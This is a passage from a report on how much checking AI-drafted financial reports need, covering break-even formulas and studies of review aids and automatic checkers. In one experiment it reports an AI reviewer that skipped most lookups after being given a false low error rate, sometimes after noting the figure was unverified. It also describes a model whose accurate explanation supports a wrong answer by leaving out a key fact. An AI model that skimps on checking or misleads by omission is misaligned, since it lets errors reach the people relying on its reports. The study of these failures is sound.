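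AI errors may really be rarer in regulated reports than in marketing studies. Finance teams reconcile figures with ledgers, auditors test or review many of them, and a board or senior officer must approve the report. Much of the text also repeats last year's wording, so an AI tool has fewer chances to fabricate details.

But errors in filings would also be much harder to see than an invented footnote, which any reader can look up. A wrong number looks like any other number, and the records that would expose it are inside the company. An outsider could spot a mismatch between an SFCR's summary and its capital table, but could not tell whether the insurer had misstated the best estimate of its liabilities or given a false reason for a change. In Workiva's survey, 47% of investors said they actively look for AI errors in company disclosures, but they have only the published document to work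 from. Audit files and supervisory returns aren't public at all.

When a company does find a mistake, it may have no reason to mention AI. It can correct a small error in the next report without explanation, and a formal correction normally describes what was wrong with the figures, not which software produced the draft. The company may not know the cause itself. KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,013 senior finance leaders in 20 countries, found that only 29% of organisations tracked where AI adoption fails. Without a record of which sentences came from a tool, a company looking back a year later can't distinguish an AI error from an accountant's.

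Workiva's survey gives some reason to think that unpublicised cases exist. If the 26% refers to its 847 top executives, about 220 of them said that an AI error had reached a board or an outside audience. Some of these executives may work for the same company, and many of the errors may have been trivial or confined to board papers. But only a handful of cases are public, so companies probably handled most of these errors privately.

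## How much checking is worth the time it takes?

A reviewer could have found many of the published errors described above within minutes. But checking everything thoroughly would use up much of the time AI saves, which was only about 17 minutes for the SFCR questions in the Irish trial.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a theoretical formula for how long a check should last. Lijo is an independent researcher who works on AI software, and nobody has tested the formula on finance professionals or anyone else. It is useful mainly for showing what the right length of a check depends on.

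### Time saved and errors let through

Lijo compares two ways of doing the same work, one with AI and one without, and follows each until someone hands over the result. An auditor then looks for errors in both sets of finished work without knowing which is which. This gives two measures:

time saved: τ = 1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI)

excess escaped errors: δ = share of finished work containing an error with AI − the same share without AI

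The first measure compares average times, so long tasks count for more than short ones. The choice of average can change the reported effect. Lijo re-analysed 246 programming tasks from an early-2025 study by the research group METR and found that AI made developers 19% slower on a typical task but added 24% to their total hours.

If AI makes work both faster and better, as it did for the SFCR questions in Ireland, there is nothing to weigh. If it makes work faster but lets more errors through, the decision depends on what an escaped error costs. Lijo calculates the cost at which the advantage disappears:

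break-even cost of an error: λ* = τ × average time without AI ÷ δ

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. It saves time overall if each extra error takes, on average, less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to correct.

Lijo illustrates this with two analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, is satisfied with it and finishes in six. The second analyst spends 28 fewer minutes than the first but leaves two errors in the brief, so that saving is lost if each error takes up more than 14 minutes of someone's time.

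### The break-even error rate

The formula for checking time uses five quantities:

- *q* is the draft error rate.
- *V* is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer has found.
- *c* is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend them.

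Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Under this model, a reviewer finds fewer new errors in each successive minute. With κ = 5, they find 18% of errors in the first minute, 63% within five minutes and 86% within ten.

After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is *q* × e^(−V/κ). The next minute finds that error with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The reviewer should therefore continue as long as

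*q* × e^(−V/κ) × (*c* − *R*) ÷ κ > 1

At the start of the check, *V* is zero. The first minute is worth spending only if *q* is above the break-even error rate:

q† = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

If it is, solving for the moment when one more minute saves exactly one minute gives the best checking time:

V* = κ × ln(*q* ÷ q†)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In Lijo's example κ is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600 minutes, so q† is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. A draft error rate of 10% then warrants about 12 minutes of checking, which saves an average of 42 minutes per draft, net of checking time. A rate of 1% warrants 50 seconds, for a net saving of about four seconds, so the reviewer loses almost nothing by skipping the check.

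The result depends heavily on *c*, which nobody has measured for regulated reports. Ten hours seems low for a wrong figure in an SFCR that the insurer has to correct and republish. Keeping κ and *R* the same and changing *c* gives these results:

| Cost of an escaped error | Break-even error rate | Best checking time if 1% of drafts are wrong | Best checking time if 10% are wrong | Clean audits needed before checking can stop |
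|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | None | None | 29 |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 50 seconds | 12 minutes | 352 |
| 100 hours | 0.083% | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | About 3,600 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0083% | 24 minutes | 35 minutes | About 36,000 |

When an error costs ten times as much, the best checking time rises by only about 12 minutes, so a team can set a reasonable checking time from a rough guess at that cost. The decision to stop checking altogether depends much more on the guess, as the last column shows.

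### Why a better model makes work faster but not cleaner

Suppose a new model cuts the draft error rate from 10% to 1%. A reviewer who follows the formula now checks for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes, and errors still escape in 0.85% of drafts. This is because the reviewer always stops when the remaining risk has fallen to q†, which depends on κ, *c* and *R* but not on the initial error rate.

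The finished work has fewer errors only when the draft error rate falls below q†. At a draft error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer stops checking, so errors go uncorrected in 0.5% of drafts.

Faster checking improves quality. A reviewer can find errors more quickly if, for example, each figure links to the right table cell. If this doubles the reviewer's speed, κ falls from 5 to 2.5 minutes and q† from 0.85% to 0.42%. At a draft error rate of 10%, the best checking time falls from 12 minutes to eight, and the reviewer misses half as many errors. At a rate of 1%, the best checking time rises to about two minutes, because the reviewer now finds more errors per minute.

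This prediction assumes that reviewers spend less time checking as soon as the model improves. A firm that kept its checking time at 12 minutes would get fewer errors with the better model, but by Lijo's calculation it would spend more time checking than the avoided errors are worth.

### How many clean audits justify less checking?

A team can stop checking once the draft error rate is below q†, but it has to estimate that rate from drafts someone has fully checked. If the rate were exactly q†, the chance of finding no errors in *k* independent drafts would be (1 − q†)ᵏ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q†, the team has to fully check enough drafts without finding an error to bring this chance below 5%. That takes about 3 ÷ q† drafts, or 352 in Lijo's example.

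At 15 minutes each, 352 audits take 88 hours, and a good tool can still fail the test by bad luck. A tool that gets 0.5% of drafts wrong is below the break-even rate, but it has only a 17% chance of producing 352 drafts in a row without an error. A tool with an error rate of 0.1% has a 70% chance. A team could allow one error instead, but it would then need about 560 audits.

The audits must also cover the kind of question whose answers the team wants to stop checking. A clean record on figures from financial statements, for example, is weak evidence that answers about shareholdings will be correct. Repeated answers from the same report also provide less evidence than independent audits, so the 300 correct solvency ratios that Hatzesberger and Nonneman collected from three reports are equivalent to far fewer than 300 independent audits, and fall well short of 352.

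*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) studies a more limited guarantee. A team has a fixed batch of answers and several ways to review them with AI. It pays for correct answers to some items until it can be sure that the best alternative would get at most a stated number more right than its chosen procedure. In some cases one correct answer would be enough, but a team that doesn't know which one to buy must pay for about half of the unresolved items on average. This guarantee covers only that batch, whereas Lijo's rule is meant to justify skipping checks on future drafts.

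### What happens when a reviewer trusts a tool too much

If a reviewer underestimates the draft error rate, the formula gives too short a check. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes it is 1%. The reviewer checks each draft for 50 seconds and seems to save about 12 minutes compared with a colleague who knows the true rate. But errors go undetected in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%, and including the time lost to those errors, the reviewer loses about 33 minutes per draft overall.

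Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold wastes about seven minutes per draft, so someone unsure of the rate should lean toward a higher estimate.

Lijo tested this idea in an experiment with AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, checked short briefs based on SEC filings. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period or two swapped digits. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' statements, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief.

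The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worth the time if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. The analysis covered 540 sessions, including those in which AI wrote the drafts. In one part of the experiment, the reviewer checked the same 40 drafts under three sets of instructions. Twelve of the drafts (30%) contained an error.

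| What the instructions gave as the error rate | Average lookups out of 9 | Briefs with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the true rate | 9 | None |
| 3% | 1.85 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with a warning to treat such claims as unverified | 2.05 | 17.5% |

With the false rate of 3%, the reviewing model made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and missed nine of the 12 errors. Based on the time values in the instructions, making fewer lookups saved about 21 minutes per brief, but the missed errors added 135 minutes. The model corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so all the missed errors came from making fewer lookups. The warning barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews that included it, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

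The experiment supports the prediction that underestimating the error rate leads to less checking and more escaped errors. Its support for the logarithmic formula is weaker. When Lijo gave the reviewer true error rates, 96% of the reviews used either no lookups or all nine, and the switch from none to nine came between error rates of 2% and 5%. The average number of lookups rose with the error rate roughly as predicted, but hardly any reviews were partial checks of the kind the formula recommends. Since the prices were in the instructions, the reviewing model may have just compared the cost of a full check with the cost of none.

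There were also no escapes at true rates of 10% or more, because nine lookups found every error. Under the formula, however, a reviewer can never be sure of having found them all.

In another part, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, drafted briefs for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither method let an error through. Lijo's rule requires 67 clean audits at a break-even rate of 4.5%. Haiku made no natural errors in 140 briefs, so the review was unnecessary by that rule.

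Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis before the main run but did not register them with an outside body. Claude helped design, run and write up the study, which used only Claude models.

### Two earlier studies

Checking time limits how much AI can speed up work, however accurate the AI becomes. If a task takes *H* minutes by hand, and with AI a person spends *P* minutes giving instructions, *L* minutes waiting and *V* minutes checking, AI can make the task at most *H* ÷ (*P* + *L* + *V*) times as fast.

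The time spent checking can put a low limit on how much AI speeds up work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on professional tasks from 44 occupations. In 220 of these tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 produced its version in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every version had been perfect, assessing them all would have limited the speed-up to 404 ÷ (109 + 4.5), or about 3.6 times. *GDPval* estimated that GPT-5's actual speed-up was only 1.12 times if an expert tried the model once and redid the task whenever the result fell short, and 1.39 times with repeated attempts.

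These estimates are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because current models would need far fewer tasks redone. The cap of 3.6 times depends on the reviewer's speed, so a better model alone would hardly change it. The cap is still rough, because the 109 minutes come from experts who were comparing and grading work, which may take more or less time than verifying it. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time firms spend reviewing work done by people, which makes AI look worse, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes it look better.

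The second study, from 2023, had 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group work with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, found that consultants with AI worked 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also chose one business problem that they expected GPT-4 to handle badly:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
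|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The last group saved 11.5 minutes compared with the group without AI, but its error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. Lijo divides the time saved by the increase in the error rate to get a break-even time of 47 minutes per error. For the group without the introduction, it is 49 minutes. AI was therefore worth using on this problem only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes, which is unlikely once a client has acted on it.

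Graders also rated the AI groups' answers as more coherent, at 7.3 and 6.9 compared with 5.9 without AI, even though the AI groups were wrong more often. A manager who judged the answers by how well they read would have preferred the AI groups' answers.

The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much. They may also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had no consequences for them. The published results fit both explanations.

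### Do reviewers know the error rate?

The formula needs an error rate for the drafts, and a reporting team rarely has one. Published tests help only if they used similar questions. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. Accuracy was 100% for copying fixed fields from fund documents, 89% for putting clients into regulatory categories and 80% for reconciling balances with transactions.

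Unlike Lijo, Ahuja also measures what share of a tool's output someone has to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. If the tool gives no sign of its confidence, a reviewer can't tell which parts to check and must check all of it. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 tests. Having the tool check its own work as well reduced the share to 44%, but errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 tests and each task took almost twice as long.

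These results come from comparing AI output with answer keys, without human reviewers. The approach also depends on confidence scores that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For summaries of real filings, the scores did this only slightly better than chance, at 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

### Does more time find more errors?

Lijo's formula assumes that every minute of checking has the same chance of finding a remaining error. This makes sense for a reviewer who checks figures against a table in random order, but not for someone making the wrong kind of check. The programmers who reran an example that couldn't reveal the error would have found nothing by doing so for another ten minutes.

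A model by Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, includes errors that no amount of review removes. Suppose one in five of the 10% of drafts that are wrong has such an error, perhaps because the answer repeats a mistake in the source. With Lijo's other numbers, the best check lasts about 11 minutes, and errors escape in 2.85% of drafts instead of 0.85%. In that case, a better AI model would reduce the share of drafts with escaped errors, provided it made fewer of the errors that reviewers can't find.

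People may also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of them on average. They missed a smaller share when the cells were more common. At 10%, taking the majority view of seven students led to even more misses, because most students were making the same mistake. If the same holds for AI drafts, adding reviewers would not always help.

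Research on older kinds of automation has found similar results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task manually.

This could reverse one of Lijo's main conclusions. Suppose a better model cuts the draft error rate from 10% to 2%, but finding an error now takes ten minutes on average instead of five. The break-even rate doubles to 1.7%, the best checking time falls to under two minutes, and reviewers miss errors in 1.7% of drafts, twice as many as with the worse model. The doubled search time is hypothetical, since no study has measured how κ changes for people who review financial reports.

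The Federal Reserve trial gives the only rough estimate of how much finance professionals gain for the time they spend checking. When its three analysts could follow up on the tool's answers, they took about 0.6 minutes longer per question, and the share of their answers that matched the answer key rose by seven percentage points. That is roughly nine extra minutes for each additional match, which would be well worth it if a wrong answer wasted an hour and the gain was not just chance.

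### What if a draft has several errors?

Lijo assumes at most one important error per draft. That assumption is reasonable for a single ratio but not for an SFCR chapter, where errors may cluster as they did in some of the investment memos.

A team can come closer to meeting the assumption by applying the formula to each claim separately. It would then need a value of κ for each kind of claim, because confirming a ratio against a table might take a minute, while testing an explanation could take half an hour.

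### Whose time counts?

Lijo counts everyone's time, including that of whoever deals with the error later. A reviewer may count only part of it. If an escaped error takes up ten hours of the firm's time but only one of the reviewer's, the reviewer's break-even error rate is 10% instead of 0.85%. At a draft error rate of 10%, the reviewer gains nothing by checking, although the firm would want a 12-minute check.

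*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. In the model, small changes in the worker's skill or in the AI can make the worker switch abruptly between these options. A better AI can even reduce quality, because it leads people who are poor at checking to stop doing the task themselves.

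Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time, but the share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. The researchers calculate that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. One person's results can't confirm the model, but a firm could use the same approach to estimate time saved, accuracy and the share of AI errors caught from its own records.

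One remedy that also follows from the model is to reward the worker for correct results or for checks the firm can observe. Experiments with people provide some evidence that incentives matter. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that paying participants for accuracy made them seek and follow AI advice less often, and their answers improved. The experiments measured reliance on the advice, not whether participants checked it against a source.

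The value of a reviewer's minute also changes during the year. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the same break-even rule as Lijo but add the delay that checking causes to other work in the queue. As the queue grows, each minute of review causes more delay, so reviewers check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. If a minute just before a deadline is worth three ordinary minutes, the best length for a check in Lijo's example falls from 12 minutes to about seven, and three times as many errors get through. Bartolucci and Vivo note that work is often both busier and harder than usual during end-of-quarter reporting, so reviewers may check less just when drafts are riskier.

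In their model, AI can also save time on average and still delay a team. In one example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of drafts come back later and need more than two hours of correction. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if the team is already busy less than about 76% of the time, tasks wait longer than before, because the occasional long correction holds up everything behind it.

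Other economic models also find that checking limits the gains from AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) classes standard reports as work that AI can produce easily but a person must still review, so human effort grows in proportion to the amount of work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that producing work with AI is getting cheaper much faster than verifying it, which pushes firms to use unverified output. Neither model calculates how many minutes a reviewer should spend checking, so Lijo's formula is more practical despite its assumptions.

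### Can a legal duty be weighed against time?

A board member or certifying officer might object that the law doesn't let them skip a check just because it costs more than it saves. Someone who signs a report has a duty to its readers, who never agreed to accept a certain number of errors in return for faster work.

The objection is strong against the part of Lijo's rule that allows checking to stop. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which examines lawyers' professional duties, concludes that a lawyer may not rely on an AI tool without any verification or review, no matter how low the tool's error rate has been.

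But the same duties call for verification in proportion to the task and the tool. If checking is expensive, a lawyer may verify what can be verified and accept some remaining risk, though this may still lead to liability. So the duty doesn't specify how much time to spend beyond the minimum, and the formula can help decide. Suppose the minimum is to compare every figure with its source, which takes four minutes. In Lijo's example, that minimum is enough as long as the draft error rate is below about 1.9%. Above that rate, the formula gives a longer checking time than the duty requires.

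Treating the duty to check as part of the expected loss from an error may describe what many people do, but it is a poor rule for deciding what they should do. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts punish invented citations, which makes not checking worse for them than checking. But if a regulator rarely punished errors, the expected loss would fall, and following the formula could mean skipping a check that the law still requires.

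## Which tools help a reviewer find an error?

Some tools speed up checking by showing the reviewer where to look, and others check part of the answer automatically. Researchers have tested both kinds, but not with finance professionals at work. The users in these studies were members of the public, students and food scientists, and the tests of automatic checks compared the software's results with answer keys.

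### Full text, passages or an explanation?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three common aids: the full source article, the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and an explanation written by AI. They randomly gave one aid to each of 162 people in the United States, who judged facts that an AI tool had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of the answers were wrong.

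| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. If *d* is the share of wrong answers that people catch, then:

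correct judgements − answers accepted = 0.3 × (2*d* − 1)

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations caught far fewer of the wrong answers, and that difference is statistically clear. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because someone who accepts almost every answer scores well when most answers are right. If only 2% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would judge 97% of answers correctly and the passage group 84%. A firm that chose its tool by overall accuracy would therefore pick explanations, even though reviewers using them would miss three times as many errors as reviewers using passages.

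Passages were nearly as good as the full article and took about a quarter less time. But people with passages rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for people with the full article. For answers that summarised or listed several things, the full article gave the best results. It was significantly better than explanations, but its lead over passages could be due to chance.

A solvency ratio is a simple answer, so a passage may be enough to check it. An explanation of why the ratio changed is closer to a summary, so the reviewer may need the whole chapter. In this study, the search used the answer's wording to find passages, so a stale ratio could lead the reviewer to the passage that seems to confirm it.

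The participants had little at stake, and some planted errors were obvious, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the aid, so the results show how well the aids work when people use them. In the workplace survey described earlier, however, about half of the employees rarely or never clicked the source links.

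### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

A passage from the source can contradict an answer. The explanations in this study were less likely to do so, because the researchers told the model to justify each answer. Some explanations still contradicted a wrong answer, and the researchers left those contradictions in.

The same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, wrote both the answers and the explanations, although participants had read that "a different AI" would check the answer.

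An explanation can be accurate and still support a wrong answer. For the incorrect solvency ratio of 115%, the tool could truthfully explain that it had divided €690m by €600m, without mentioning that €690m is only the Tier 1 capital. A reader who opened the own funds table would see the full €840m near the €690m figure.

People with explanations trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 in the full-article group. They did not trust their aid more than the other groups trusted theirs, so a firm that asked its staff only whether they trusted the explanations would miss this effect.

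Irons and colleagues relate their result to older research on automation, in which people usually benefit when a machine gathers information but get worse at noticing errors when it also recommends a decision. They tested only one style of explanation. Earlier studies suggest that showing arguments for and against an answer may reduce over-reliance, though not eliminate it.

### Pointing to the sentences most worth checking

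In a long answer, the reviewer also has to decide where to start. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that marks doubtful words, sentences and connections in an AI-written text. The tool ranks them by how likely they are to be wrong, describes the possible problem and suggests how to check it. The ranking relies mainly on signals recorded while the model writes, such as the probability of each word.

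The 18 participants were regular AI users aged 18 to 26. Each checked two texts about people, historical events or science, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could make five checks per text and then had to write a note for a teammate who would use it.

| | Confidence labels | U-Lens | Statistically significant? |
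|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes | Yes |
| Checks spent on items without an error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Quality of the handover note, 0 to 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 | Yes |
| Correct judgements about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% | No |
| Quality of the written reasons for each judgement, 0 to 5 | 4.08 | 4.29 | No |

Participants also found the work less demanding with U-Lens. The tool clearly helped them find errors, but it may not have helped them decide what was true. Almost everything they checked with U-Lens contained an error, yet more than a quarter of their judgements were wrong.

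The study didn't measure how many errors people missed in text that U-Lens had not marked. One participant said there was "no way" they would verify an unmarked sentence, and six felt that jumping between marked items could make them lose sight of the whole text.

Mei and colleagues also avoided texts that were nearly free of errors. In an SFCR draft with few errors, many of the highest-ranked items would be correct, so reviewers would waste more checks. The ranking could also miss a figure taken from the wrong column, because a model may copy last year's ratio with as much confidence as this year's.

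### Does a confidence score track correctness?

Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of answers scored at 90% are right. In the tests on regulated financial documents described in the previous section, scores for summaries of real filings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Some tools estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Ko and colleagues tested this by asking 250 clear finance questions five times each. When they kept only the answers with the most agreement, which covered 84% of the questions, 7.6% of those answers were wrong. Their own tool, VerifiQuant, answered the same share of questions and got 3.3% of them wrong. All five answers matched on 210 of the 250 questions, so agreement did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

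Agreement among a model's repeated answers can also stay high when every answer is wrong. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) gave a small 2023 model, Mistral-7B, passages from company filings and asked each question five times. With the correct passage, the answers agreed 55% of the time, and the majority answer was right for half of the questions. The researchers then replaced the key figure in each passage with a plausible wrong one. Agreement rose to 59%, while accuracy fell to zero.

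Sometimes a confidence score doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. FinVeriQA, the question-answering tool in the same study, displayed a confidence of 0.87 with an answer about Nvidia's revenue that used AMD's figures. The score measured confidence that the software had identified the type of question correctly.

### How automatic checks work

Suppose a tool says that the example insurer's solvency ratio is 140%, based on own funds of €840m and a requirement of €600m. Software can check this in four ways:

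1. It can trace each number to its source by looking for €840m and €600m in the cited table.
2. It can recalculate the answer, which would expose a ratio of 104%.
3. It can test whether totals agree, for example whether the classes of capital add up to €840m and whether the summary gives the same ratio as the table.
4. It can decline to answer, or ask for more information, if the question doesn't say whether it concerns the insurer or its group.

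A reviewer who only traces each number to its source will miss the errors that Zhu and colleagues call "right number, wrong account". These errors made up 67.5% to 81.8% of faulty claims, depending on the model. On questions about the combined shareholdings of affiliated investment managers, about 91% of claims passed the check on the number, but fewer than half passed the check on its meaning.

Guan and colleagues' tool, FinVerify, therefore checks both. First, an AI model lists the numbers behind an answer, each with its period, unit and company and a quotation from the source. Software then discards any quotation that isn't in the source or doesn't contain the number.

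FinVerify then applies fixed rules to check whether the source was already public at the relevant date, the numbers are comparable, the arithmetic and totals are correct, and the formula is the right one. It rejects an answer if it can prove that a rule was broken, makes no decision if evidence is missing, and accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes.

One of its tests shows why checking totals matters. A model gave Texas Instruments' total current assets as $8,946 million, the sum of four items in the filing. The items and the addition were correct, but the filing's total also includes a fifth item, inventories of $4,804 million. FinVerify calculated the correct total of $13,750 million and rejected the answer.

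The rules still depend on the AI model's notes, so if the model records the wrong period or unit for a figure, later checks can go wrong. Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

### How many errors do these checks catch?

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an AI judge, a model that reads the question, evidence and answer and then accepts or rejects the answer. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. The table shows three of their five tests.

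| Test | Checker | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 subtotals from SEC filings | FinVerify | 94 | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| | AI judge | 92 | 4 | 247 | 3 |
| 357 longer financial analyses | FinVerify | 135 | 21 | 65 | 67 |
| | AI judge | 69 | 120 | 12 | 1 |
| 600 questions about a short text and table | FinVerify | 25 | 49 | 46 | 83 |
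| | AI judge | 67 | 26 | 333 | 24 |

FinVerify was nearly perfect on the subtotals because US companies file their figures with machine-readable labels that identify each number and show how the totals add up. When it had only a short text and a table, it accepted about twice as many wrong answers as it rejected. An SFCR in PDF form is closer to the second case, unless the insurer also connects the tool to the standard tables it files with its supervisor.

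The comparison with the AI judge isn't entirely fair, since FinVerify had extra evidence in the first two tests. In the second test, the researchers had also used the same wrong answers to decide which kinds of error FinVerify should look for.

False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. FinVerify rejected 3.4% of the correct answers in the first test. At the same rates, if ten of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would catch nearly all ten and raise about 34 false alarms. A reviewer could manage that many, but the AI judge would raise nearly 490.

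*FinReporting* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a more cautious role for AI. Fixed rules extract 18 standard items from a company's financial statements. An AI model may then keep each value, correct it if the model can cite evidence, or send it to a person. The test covered filings from the United States, Japan and China but left out banks and insurers.

| | Accuracy, simple AI pipeline | Accuracy, FinReporting | Items sent to a person, simple AI pipeline | Items sent to a person, FinReporting |
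|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89.4% | 90.2% | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| Japan | 88.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| China | 78.2% | 82.1% | 26.7% | 40.6% |

For US filings, people had to review ten more items in every hundred, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Accuracy rose more for Chinese filings, where the software had to read figures from PDFs. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the items sent to a person were wrong, so their results don't give a false-alarm rate.

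Six AI models were each about 90% accurate on the US filings, but the share of items flagged for a person to check ranged from 9% to 100%. Because flagging depended so heavily on the model, a firm should test how often its chosen model flags items before planning staff time around the flags.

### When the tool should ask instead of answering

VerifiQuant, the tool by Ko and colleagues, deals with questions that have no single valid answer. Before calculating, it checks whether a formula in its library of 250 financial formulas fits the question, whether all the inputs are present and plausible, and whether the user has settled choices such as the start or end of a period. If a check fails, it stops and reports the reason.

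In one test, a previous share price of $2.50 implied a weekly gain of 6,500%. Two simpler systems reported that gain, but VerifiQuant stopped because the formula's rules flag any change above 200%.

On the 80 questions with no valid answer, VerifiQuant wrongly gave a number in 10.4% of cases. The model described earlier, which was instructed to look for flaws, did so in 27.5% of cases, and a model without those instructions did so in 48.8%. VerifiQuant had the biggest advantage on ambiguous questions, where it gave a number for 22%, compared with 80% for the model with instructions. When an input was missing, the model with instructions never gave a number.

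This caution also reduced the number of correct answers. VerifiQuant answered 81% of the 250 clear questions correctly, compared with 92% for the model with instructions. In another test, of 199 questions that needed formulas missing from the library, VerifiQuant declined to answer 89%, while an ordinary system got 95% right.

A reporting team could use such a tool for a small set of repeated calculations, like solvency ratios, but it would hinder work on open-ended questions. It also can't detect whether an input came from the right row, so it would accept Tier 1 capital in place of total own funds.

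A simulated user replied when a system asked for a missing input or an unsettled choice. After one reply, VerifiQuant answered 73% of these questions correctly and the model with instructions answered 69%, and neither gave a wrong number after a reply. A team could therefore get much of the benefit by instructing its existing tool to ask, at least when information is missing.

### Does a passed check give false assurance?

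A reviewer who sees a "verified" mark may stop looking for errors. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, writing that "an accepted claim is not an audit opinion". They intend FinVerify to alert a human reviewer, and it does not approve answers. A passed check covers one answer and only the rules that applied to it, whereas an audit opinion covers a company's financial statements as a whole, including whether something important is missing.

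The mark is also much more reliable on some tasks than on others. One of the 485 subtotals that FinVerify accepted was wrong, compared with 21 of the 90 longer analyses it accepted (23%). A reviewer who learned to trust the mark on subtotals, and then trusted it as much on analyses, would miss many errors.

Rajpurohit and colleagues saw an automatic check pass two answers about the wrong company. They asked FinVeriQA about Nvidia's revenue and margins and about the outlook in Alphabet's annual report, but both answers described sample data from AMD. The check confirmed that each number appeared in the tool's own notes and that each cited item existed. It did not compare the company in the notes with the company in the question. It also did not test for omissions, so the Nvidia answer passed without mentioning margins.

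None of these studies measured whether finance staff check less after seeing such a mark, but the experiment with AI explanations suggests that they might. A more specific message would be harder to misread, for example "€840m found in the own funds table, 2025 column; reason for the change not checked".

### Is a second AI model an independent check?

Two checks are independent if one is no more likely to miss an error when the other has missed it. If two independent checks each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4%. A second check catches no additional errors if it misses the same ones as the first.

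The evidence a check uses can matter as much as the model. In the experiment with altered passages, Rajpurohit and colleagues compared two simple software checks on 60 wrong answers. The check that searched for the answer's figure in the altered passage given to the model flagged 35% of the answers, while the check that searched the original passage flagged 77%.

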